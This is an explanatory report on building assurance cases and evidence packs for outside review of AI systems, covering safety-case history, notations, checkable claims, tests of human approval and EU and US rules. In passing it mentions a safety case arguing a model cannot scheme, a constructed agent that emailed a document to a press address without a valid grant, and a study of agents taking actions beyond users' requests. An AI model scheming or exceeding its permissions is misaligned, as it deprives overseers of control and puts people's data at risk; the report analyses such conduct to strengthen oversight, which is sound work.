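# Assurance cases and evidence packs for AI systems: how they are built for outside review

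## What an assurance case is and who reads it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property can be security, reliability, fairness or anything else that matters to the people who rely on the system. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Nuclear operators, railways and offshore oil companies have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to write them for their models.

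Published definitions of an assurance case differ in how strong the argument must be. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument" that a system will operate as intended, for a defined application in a defined environment. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), is stricter. It requires the argument to be convincing and also sound, meaning that the logic is valid and every premise is true. Taken literally, this means that a document with one false premise is not an assurance case. Nobody can be sure of every premise at the time of writing, so in practice the reader has to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a useful default, which is to treat the system as unsafe until the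 argument convinces the reader otherwise.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is material that helps show whether the claim is true, such as test results, logs and design documents. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim.

Suppose an AI agent in an office summarises documents and emails the summaries, and somebody wants to know whether it could leak them.

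- Claim: the agent cannot send a summary to anyone outside the firm.
- Smaller claim about email: the mail server refuses every message from the agent's account to an outside address. Evidence: the server's log of a test in which staff tried to send such messages.
- Smaller claim about other channels: the agent has no way to send data except through that mail account. Evidence: an export of the agent's permissions, listing every tool and network connection it can reach.

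The argument is that a summary can leave the firm only by email or by some other channel, and the two smaller claims rule out both. This is worth writing down, even though it seems obvious, because otherwise the reader must guess why the log file and the permissions file matter and can't check the reasoning for gaps. For instance, a colleague who receives a summary could forward it to a competitor. The claim covers only what the agent sends, so a reader who cares about forwarding needs a different claim. The permissions file also describes the settings only on the day of the export, and somebody may change them later.

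Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case might look like for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They divide the case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is a probability below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model is incapable of serious harm because it falls short of a list of capability red lines, and the evidence includes evaluation reports and the findings of outside testers. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, plus a set amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

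They offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is sound. The difficulty is that no test can directly measure a rate of one in ten million a year, so the case depends almost entirely on the reasoning that leads from "the model failed these tasks" to "the model will not kill a thousand people".

### Two notations and a standard

Until the 1990s, safety cases presented their arguments almost entirely in prose. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* says this prose was often unclear, badly structured and hard to follow. York has an interest in saying so because its researchers invented GSN as an alternative, but the criticism is believable to anyone who has read a long engineering report.

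Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls "goals". Parallelograms hold "strategies", which explain how smaller goals add up to a larger one, and circles hold "solutions", which point to items of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows link the shapes but may not form loops, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly.

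Claims Arguments Evidence, or CAE, is a simpler scheme from the British firm Adelard, named after its three main elements. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets an author omit the argument and link a claim straight to its support if the approach is straightforward or the audience knows it well. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published AI example that omits the argument and links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Their objection seems right even under Adelard's own rule, because the step from a set of test results to "no risk" is far from straightforward.

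Neither notation makes an argument true, as SCSC states explicitly. A large diagram can also mislead. Charles Haddon-Cave, an English judge, led the inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft and read its safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls GSN drawings that were yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 gives the field a common vocabulary. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) is the newest edition of the first part, which covers terms and concepts. The other parts cover the structure of the case, integrity levels (grades of rigour that depend on the risk) and assurance work over a system's life. The part on structure prescribes no notation, so GSN, CAE and plain prose are all acceptable. It also places no requirements on the quality of the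 contents, so a case that follows it can still be weak.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the practice in Britain to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The Act required every nuclear plant to have a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions calls for an adequate safety case. Other industries mostly adopted the idea after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident at Seveso in Italy followed in 1976. By 1984 British regulations required manufacturers who handled dangerous substances to write safety reports. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea and 167 people died. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should submit a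 safety case for each installation.

The principle throughout was that whoever creates a risk should work out how to control it and then show the regulator. Wilkinson, who worked in offshore safety regulation, thinks most of the safety benefit comes from preparing the case rather than from the finished document. He gives the example of an oil company that, while writing its case, noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This is an anecdote from a supporter of the method. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

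In another well-documented case, the method failed. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. The military had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers, and Haddon-Cave found that it left 40% of the risks without proper closure or mitigation. These included the risk that destroyed the aircraft, which was fuel close to very hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression. He called the wider culture "paper safety" and complained that authors set out to argue that the aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. He wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, call them "risk cases", and have them written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

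Safety cases came to AI later than to other industries. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI, pointing to their use in six British industries. They described a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use such cases. They also distinguished the safety case, which covers one system, from the safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds and says what the company will do when a model crosses them. A safety case may rest on the framework, but then it also has to explain why staying below the thresholds means the risk is acceptable.

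Three large developers now produce documents of this kind. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that a model cannot scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes), and outsiders examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Anthropic publishes its arguments as risk reports. OpenAI is more tentative. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

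Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, doubt that AI safety cases have kept what made the originals useful. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. AI safety cases tend to start from a finished model and argue that testers could not find anything too dangerous in it. This fairly describes the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, though they mention that in some fields the case begins before the system exists. OpenAI's attention to training runs addresses part of the criticism.

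### Neighbouring documents

People often use "assurance case" loosely for any serious-looking safety document. The usual candidates differ as follows.

| Item | What the reader gets | Relation to an assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Results of one or more tests | Supplies evidence, and leaves open whether the results are enough |
| Audit | An auditor's findings against fixed criteria | Can test the case or the evidence in it |
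| Certificate | A body's statement that something met a standard | Can serve as one item of evidence |
| System card | A developer's description of a system, its tests and its limits | Holds many of the same facts, often with no argument joining them |
| Risk report | A developer's argument about how large a risk its models pose | A close relative, and an assurance case in all but name if it argues from evidence to a definite claim |

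The system card is the hardest document to distinguish from an assurance case. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposes a template for one and treats the completed card as the assurance case itself. Buhl and colleagues would also require an explanation of why the information gives sufficient assurance before calling it a safety case. Their test is better for outside reviewers, who can dispute an argument but can do little with a completed form except note the gaps.

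An operator can pass an audit with a bad safety case if the auditors check only the paperwork. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector told the inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Evidence packs, runs and scores

"Evidence pack" has no settled definition, and companies use the phrase for almost any bundle of compliance documents. The nearest formal term is ISO/IEC/IEEE's "assurance case report", which contains the main claim and an index complete enough for a reader to assemble the whole case. This report uses "evidence pack" in a similar sense, to mean the indexed set of records, methods and analyses that a reviewer receives, with each item tied to the claim it supports.

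Much of the evidence pack for an AI system comes from runs. A run is one execution of the system on one task, in a test or in use. For example, if someone asks the hypothetical office agent to summarise a contract and email it to a colleague, the agent's work on that request is one run. The run record stores the inputs and outputs, the agent's actions, the software versions, the times and the result.

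A system-level score is a single figure or grade for the whole system, which an analyst computes from many run records or from ratings of the system's components. If the agent picks the wrong recipient in 3 of 600 runs, its error rate of 0.5% is a system-level score. The argument covers whether 0.5% is good enough and whether those 600 tasks resembled a normal month's work at the firm.

### The readers

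ISO/IEC/IEEE allows the same system to have different assurance cases for different audiences. In the usual process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision.

The reader may be a board or a chief executive deciding whether to release a model. Executives will not read the logs, so they need the main claim in plain words, the largest remaining risks, and the points on which the reviewer was not satisfied. Without these, they may sign off without proper scrutiny, as happened with the Nimrod case, which those responsible approved during a PowerPoint session.

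A regulator needs commitments precise enough to enforce. In the British regimes that Wilkinson describes, an operator who departs from an accepted safety case commits an offence. The regulator also needs a way to check the safety case against the installation itself, because inspectors have found poor safety cases at well-run installations and others that made a poor installation look better than it was.

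Outside reviewers need the underlying records and the methods behind them as well as the summary, more material than any other reader, because their job is to find flaws in the argument. They also need the skill to challenge a case's assumptions. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whom Haddon-Cave cites, observed that this skill is too often missing, even where people can write a case.

A buyer mainly worries about whether the claim covers their own use of the system. Powell and Oswald, writing about security agencies that buy AI from industry, say that supplier and customer should ideally write the case together, since the supplier knows the system and the customer knows the job. But suppliers may not want to share everything. For this problem, the British data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests in *Argument-based assurance cases* a plain summary for the people affected by the system's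 decisions, a fuller version for experts, and a repository of sensitive evidence that only certain assessors and auditors can open.

An insurer has to put a price on failure, so a verdict of "safe enough" is of limited use. It needs an estimate of how often the system fails and what each failure costs, along with the conditions under which the estimate holds.

The people who run the system day to day are easy to leave off the list of readers. Very few staff at the Nimrod aircraft's home base knew it had a safety case, though they knew more than anyone about how it flew and what went wrong with it.

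## Claims that an outsider can check

Outside readers of an assurance case depend on its top-level claim, which the rest of the case supports. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check, because a bank's risk officer and an insurer could both agree with it and mean different things. A usable claim specifies the system and its version, the setting of use, the property, the acceptable level, the period for which the claim holds, and the decision it supports.

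### What a top-level claim has to fix

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form of claim for AI agents at financial firms. In one example, an agent handles payment exceptions at a bank. It may read, analyse, draft and write to internal systems, but it may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank. A person approves every material action. The claim lapses after a set period, or earlier if a listed change occurs, such as the vendor shipping a new model.

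If a claim leaves out the system and version, the reader cannot tell which agent the evidence is about. Hsu and colleagues identify a system by its model, surrounding software, tools, credentials and hosting, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. For the same reason, they accept a vendor's product tests as evidence towards a claim about a deployment, but never as a substitute for that claim.

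If a claim doesn't state the setting it applies to, people use good results on one job to justify using the system for another. Somebody might ask an agent tested on market research to handle margin calls (demands that an investor put up more money), and they couldn't tell from the claim that the tests never covered this.

A claim should also define its property carefully, because a reader who sees only the word "reliable" may assume it covers fairness, data governance and cybersecurity. Hsu and colleagues define reliability as staying within intended bounds and state that their claim excludes all three.

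The acceptable level is often the vaguest part. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazardous event when the damage reaches billions of dollars or when somebody could foresee a certain number of deaths, and who decides. Google DeepMind's scheming case left "severe harm" undefined. Averages can also hide a critical failure, so Hsu and colleagues set pass-or-fail floors. A bank whose agent fails a safety floor cannot issue the claim, however well the agent does on average.

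If a claim doesn't state the period it covers, someone may quote it in November when it dates from March and the model has been updated twice since. Hsu and colleagues mention the option of having every claim expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. This seems a sensible default for agents, since their models and tools change so often.

It is easy to forget to state which decision the evidence is meant to support. Evidence that justifies letting ten employees try an agent may be far too weak to justify offering it to every customer. In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues explain, a named "risk owner" either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. That person needs to know what use of the system they are accepting the risk for.

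### Rewriting a sentence so that it can be checked

A claim can specify all of this and still be impossible to check, because nobody has said which records would settle it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) addresses this problem with a constructed example in which no real agent ran.

A firm has a document agent that may read one folder of papers, summarise them and email documents. Unlike the office agent in the earlier example, it may email outsiders with permission. An authorization server, separate from the agent, issues each permission as a signed "grant". Every external email passes through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and computes a hash of each attachment (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes). The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

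Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the decision rule. The reviewer must be able to obtain the records, and everyone must settle all four things before anybody reads the records.

The idea comes from accounting. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial accounts. Before accepting a job, practitioners have to determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can probably get the evidence they need. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the standard excludes vague descriptions of expectations. In Zhao's version, the criteria are the policy and the evidence is the records. Zhao leaves out sampling, the auditor's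 independence and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), so the verdict is not a professional audit opinion.

Settling the terms first matters because an operator who has already seen the logs can adjust the claim to fit them. If the logs show that an email to a journalist had no approval, the operator might quietly redefine "external" as "to clients". The IAASB forbids practitioners to accept a change of terms without reasonable justification. Even when a change is justified, they may not disregard the evidence they gathered before it.

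For the document agent, the rewriting goes as follows.

1. Policy and version: the firm's policy P-7, version 3, says what counts as approval. Each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the email went out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient.
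2. Actions and period: the claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026.
3. Records and writers: the agent writes its own log, the authorization server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log. The operator, the firm's identity team and its IT department respectively hand these over.
4. Decision rule: the reviewer uses the delivery log, if it is complete for March, to establish which emails went out, and then looks for a valid grant for each one.

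The revised claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7.

This claim is much narrower than the original sentence. It covers one month and one version of the policy, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents at once. It also does not cover emails without attachments. That is a serious omission because the agent's job includes writing summaries, and it could paste a confidential one into the body of an email without making the claim false.

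The new claim is stricter in one respect, because a click in the agent's own chat window no longer counts as approval. In the constructed case, the agent emailed a document to a press address on 6 March after such a click, with no grant to cover the email. The firm could insist under the original sentence that a person had approved the email, but it cannot do so under P-7.

The rewritten claim also describes the past, but it is usually used to make a decision about the future. A clean record in March supports trusting the agent in April only if April's work, software and staff are similar, and the assurance case has to argue separately that they are.

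### Three verdicts

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one action within the claim's scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if the records show that the reviewer has a record of every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the reviewer names the missing record.

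Suppose the agent sent 400 emails with attachments in March. A single email without a grant makes the claim false. To support the claim, the reviewer has to match all 400 to grants and have good reason to believe there was no 401st. An independent record such as the gateway's can provide that reason, but the agent's own log cannot, because whatever caused the agent to skip the approval may also have caused it to skip the log entry. Zhao proves this under stated assumptions and examines the March claim under five states of the evidence.

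The grant log must be complete for the relevant period before an outsider can use a missing grant to contradict a claim. If the server has lost an hour of its log, the lack of an entry doesn't show whether somebody approved an email sent in that hour.

Financial auditors recognise part of this asymmetry. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's American standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. It also accepts that an effective control can have occasional deviations, so a claim that "every" email had approval is stricter than auditors normally require. A firm could claim instead that at least 99% of emails had approval. This may be more realistic, but one exception would no longer disprove the claim, and the reviewer would have to estimate a rate.

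"Undecidable" is a finding about the records, and Zhao warns against reporting it as a violation. But it still matters to whoever must decide whether the agent may keep emailing clients. If they treat a system as unsafe until the argument convinces them, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, the lost log counts against the firm. That seems fair, since the firm was best placed to keep it.

### Six common claims

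Zhao applies the same approach to six claims that operators often make.

| Claim as stated | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records that identify the model, tool definitions and system controls, all matching the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | Each action, with details such as the recipient, matched in both directions against an independent record that all such actions must reach | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
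| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each action, a grant that a person approved, valid at the time and covering the action's details | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the action and approval records | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
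| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The exact system and tool version tested, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

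The first claim is harder to check than it looks. A draft guideline on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A firm could follow it fully and still not document the approval step that its system's safety depends on.

How easily an outsider can check the claim that a system follows a policy depends largely on the policy. A reviewer can use a log to check whether an email went to a permitted address, but someone has to read the summary in the email to tell whether it reveals a client's identity, which clients probably care about more.

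Zhao illustrates the claim about evaluations with CatchBench, a benchmark from the same research group. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and scores methods for spotting over-privilege, meaning more access than the agent's task needs. A set of rules drawn from security guidance scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration as over-privileged scored 0.601. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the sources, and on two of the six they were slightly lower than the scores for flagging everything. A buyer who saw only the overall score would learn very little about how the rules would perform on their own agents.

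The approach is still a proposal. Zhao did not test it, but describes how someone could by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often reviewers reach the right verdict.

### Does the human check exist, run and work?

Claims about human oversight conflate three things. The first is that the control exists, meaning that the agent's settings included an approval step on the day somebody checked. The second is that the control operated throughout the period, so every relevant email in March went through that step. The third is that the control works, so the people approving emails stop the ones that should not go out.

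Auditors make a similar distinction. Under the PCAOB's standard, they test design effectiveness by checking whether a control would prevent or detect material errors if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed. They test operating effectiveness by checking whether the control runs as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

Buyers of software services may be familiar with SOC reports, which accountants write about a supplier's controls. According to Deloitte, a Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report adds tests of how they operated over six to twelve months. A buyer who receives only a Type 1 report has no test results for the rest of the year.

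The auditors' terms do not match the three claims exactly. An approval button that shows only "Send this email?" exists but is poorly designed, because nobody could use it to catch a wrong attachment. To show that the control works, the firm must show that it is well designed and that people use it properly.

The PCAOB ranks the tests of a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never sufficient, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a supplier's answers to a questionnaire. For the document agent, performing the control again could mean giving a sample of March's approval requests to a second qualified person and comparing their decisions with the original ones.

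*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, rather than just checking for "an approval widget". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, identifies ways to evaluate oversight as one of the things that make it effective.

### An approval without understanding

Suppose, in a variation on the constructed case, that the grant log contains a proper approval for an email. The recipient and the hash match, and the gateway delivered the email a few seconds later. But the employee who approved it had seen only a file name and thought the file was a different document.

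The email complied with P-7, so it counts in favour of the March claim. The control still failed, because the person who was supposed to stop a confidential document from leaving the firm approved its release. Zhao accepts that no grant or confirmation can show what somebody understood. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An approval log is not evidence that they can do either of these things.

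An approval in a log is weak evidence of a good decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Another group set standing rules in advance, but mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval. The tasks were simulated, and some participants may have understood an extra action and been happy with it, so the 40% is a poor guide to how often trained staff would approve actions they should have refused.

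User approval doesn't always involve an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

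A reviewer can examine how approvers behave as a group, but cannot recover what any one of them was thinking. Hsu and colleagues propose classifying an agent as working under human approval only if the logs show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If the logs show that people accept proposals reflexively, the agent moves to a more autonomous category, regardless of its settings. The researchers also suggest adding harmless but clearly wrong proposals to the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the approvers catch.

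This gives the firm a claim that a reviewer can check, such as "in March, approvers rejected at least 45 of 50 planted emails with a wrong recipient or attachment". Hsu and colleagues admit that nobody has yet validated the thresholds in the field, and they leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Approval times are also hard to interpret, since two seconds may be plenty for a routine document to a familiar recipient. Still, a catch rate is far better evidence of whether oversight works than a complete set of approvals.

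### Do narrow claims miss what matters?

A claim can be easy to check partly because it leaves out what the client cares about. A client who wants to know that the agent will not leak their secrets may get only a statement about attachments in March. The firm also usually writes its own claims, so it can choose the ones it expects to pass.

The IAASB's standard for accountants illustrates this problem with an organisation that commissions a report on a few programmes with good environmental results, while its more significant programmes did worse and go unreported. The standard suggests that the practitioner consider whether the chosen part meets the readers' needs. Criteria must not leave out factors that could reasonably affect those readers' decisions, and criteria designed for one job are unsuitable if the resulting report misleads. By this standard, the March claim is suitable for an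 IT manager who wants to know whether the grant system is working, but not for a client who is worried about leaks.

The firm should also say what the claim does not cover. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that when the record of a decision omits its limits, people read "accepted" as "true" and "released" as "cleared for any use", and so wants each record to state what it does not establish. Somebody has to read the entries and judge whether they are specific enough to use, because a form with a box for limitations does not ensure a useful answer. An automated check of Brandes's own earlier record format accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. Only evidence from outside the record can show whether the entries are true.

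The objection is right about a case with only narrow claims, which could pass every check and still be the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave complained about. But the firm can keep "the agent does not leak client information" as its top-level claim and put the March claim underneath it. It would also need a claim about emails without attachments, a measured catch rate for the approvers, and some evidence about what the summaries reveal. Logs will not provide the evidence about the summaries, so people will have to read a sample of them, and the firm should tell the client that this part of the case depends on those readers' judgement.

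## What laws, standards and company policies require the evidence to show

Laws and standards limit a firm's freedom to choose its own claims by specifying what it must show, who gets to see it and, occasionally, which records it must keep. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the system itself and makes the company that sells the system show that it meets them. American state laws mostly require a developer to publish its own safety rules and then hold the developer to them.

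### The EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. The constructed office agent probably falls under neither annex. If the firm has it summarise job applications and suggest whom to interview, Annex III probably covers it, even though the software is the same.

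Article 11 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. This documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's purpose, version and architecture
- the data used to build it
- the risk management system
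- an assessment of the human oversight it needs
- the performance metrics and why they are appropriate
- test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Annex IV requires most of the material needed for an assurance case, but it does not require a structured argument connecting that material. A provider can therefore file every item and leave the regulator to work out why the test results are good enough.

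Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") monitor how it operates. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, so if a job applicant complains a year after being rejected, the relevant entries may be gone.

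Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. The evidence that oversight works is therefore split between the provider and the deployer, and Article 14 does not require either of them to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

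The provider also has to complete a conformity assessment before sale, to show that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does this itself by checking its own documentation and quality management and then signing a declaration. The first outsider to read a recruitment tool's file may therefore well be an official investigating a complaint. An outside assessor, called a notified body, takes part in assessing some biometric systems and Annex I products whose existing rules require one.

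None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites a practical reason for the delay: the standards, assessment systems and European Commission guidelines were unfinished.

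A system already on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside these duties until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private company that buys a recruitment tool in November 2027 may therefore get one that the Act does not require to keep logs, so it would be sensible to require logging in the contract.

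### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025). Providers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market.

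The Model Report is the closest thing in these rules to a safety case. In it, the company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin is left, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The company also has to provide some of the underlying records, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples could expose a badly broken test, such as one in which the model never received the task, but they are much too few to reliably reveal a rare problem. If 1% of an evaluation's runs were faulty, five random samples would include a faulty one only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need to do so to check any claim that depends on a low failure rate.

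The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. The company may skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it searched properly and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are few, though a company that doesn't want outside testing has little reason to search hard.

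### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which train models using the most computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents.

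The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can also violate the law by departing from its own framework. In practice, a developer mainly has to show that it did what its framework describes, which is easier when the framework is vague.

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check this claim. An August 2025 version of the bill, analysed in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), had a section on independent audits, but the final law does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without strong third-party verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group advocates for a tougher law, but its worry is reasonable,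 since an official who sees only summaries will have trouble spotting a subtle falsehood in them.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably, as a way to generate evidence while regulators are still learning what to require. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they disclose. The researchers call the law a first step, and in effect concede that the verification part is unfinished. They write that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives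 the companies' reports.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The text on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. A company may pay market rates to the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a later lawsuit over harm from the system, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

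New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires an outside audit.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). This is an advance on California, because someone outside the company will have to look at the records. But a developer can comply fully with a weak framework, so a clean audit will not by itself show that its models are safe.

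### The standards behind the laws

Lawmakers leave much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised) gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers. Most of the relevant standards are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
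|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | At the final-draft stage in September |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging for the AI Act | Draft, awaiting approval in September |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight for the AI Act | Draft, public enquiry closed on 7 October |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documents about datasets and models | Voluntary draft, comments closed on 16 September |
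| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing assessments of AI systems | Draft, comments closed on 6 October |

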